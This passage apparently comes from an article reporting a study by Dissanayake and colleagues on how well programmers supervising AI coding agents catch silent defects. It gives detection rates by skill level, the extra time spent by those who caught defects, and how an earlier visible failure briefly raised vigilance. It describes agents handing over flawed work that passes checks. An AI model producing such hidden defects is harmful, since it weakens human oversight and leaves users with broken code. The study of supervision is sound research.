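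Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent. Griffiths and colleagues found the same relation between skill and detection in air traffic control, and both results have the same weakness, since more skilled people may also be more careful in general. The percentages are also rough, because the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Still, experience of using AI agents made no measurable difference, and frequent users should have done better if practice at delegating were enough to make a good supervisor.

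People who caught the defects spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who missed them (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8) and spent a larger share of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading. An employer who judged supervision by visible activity would therefore have favored the people who missed the defects.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only until the agent next got a task right. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task in which the agent had failed the check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty, but it rests on few cases, and a visible failure earlier in the session made no difference overall.
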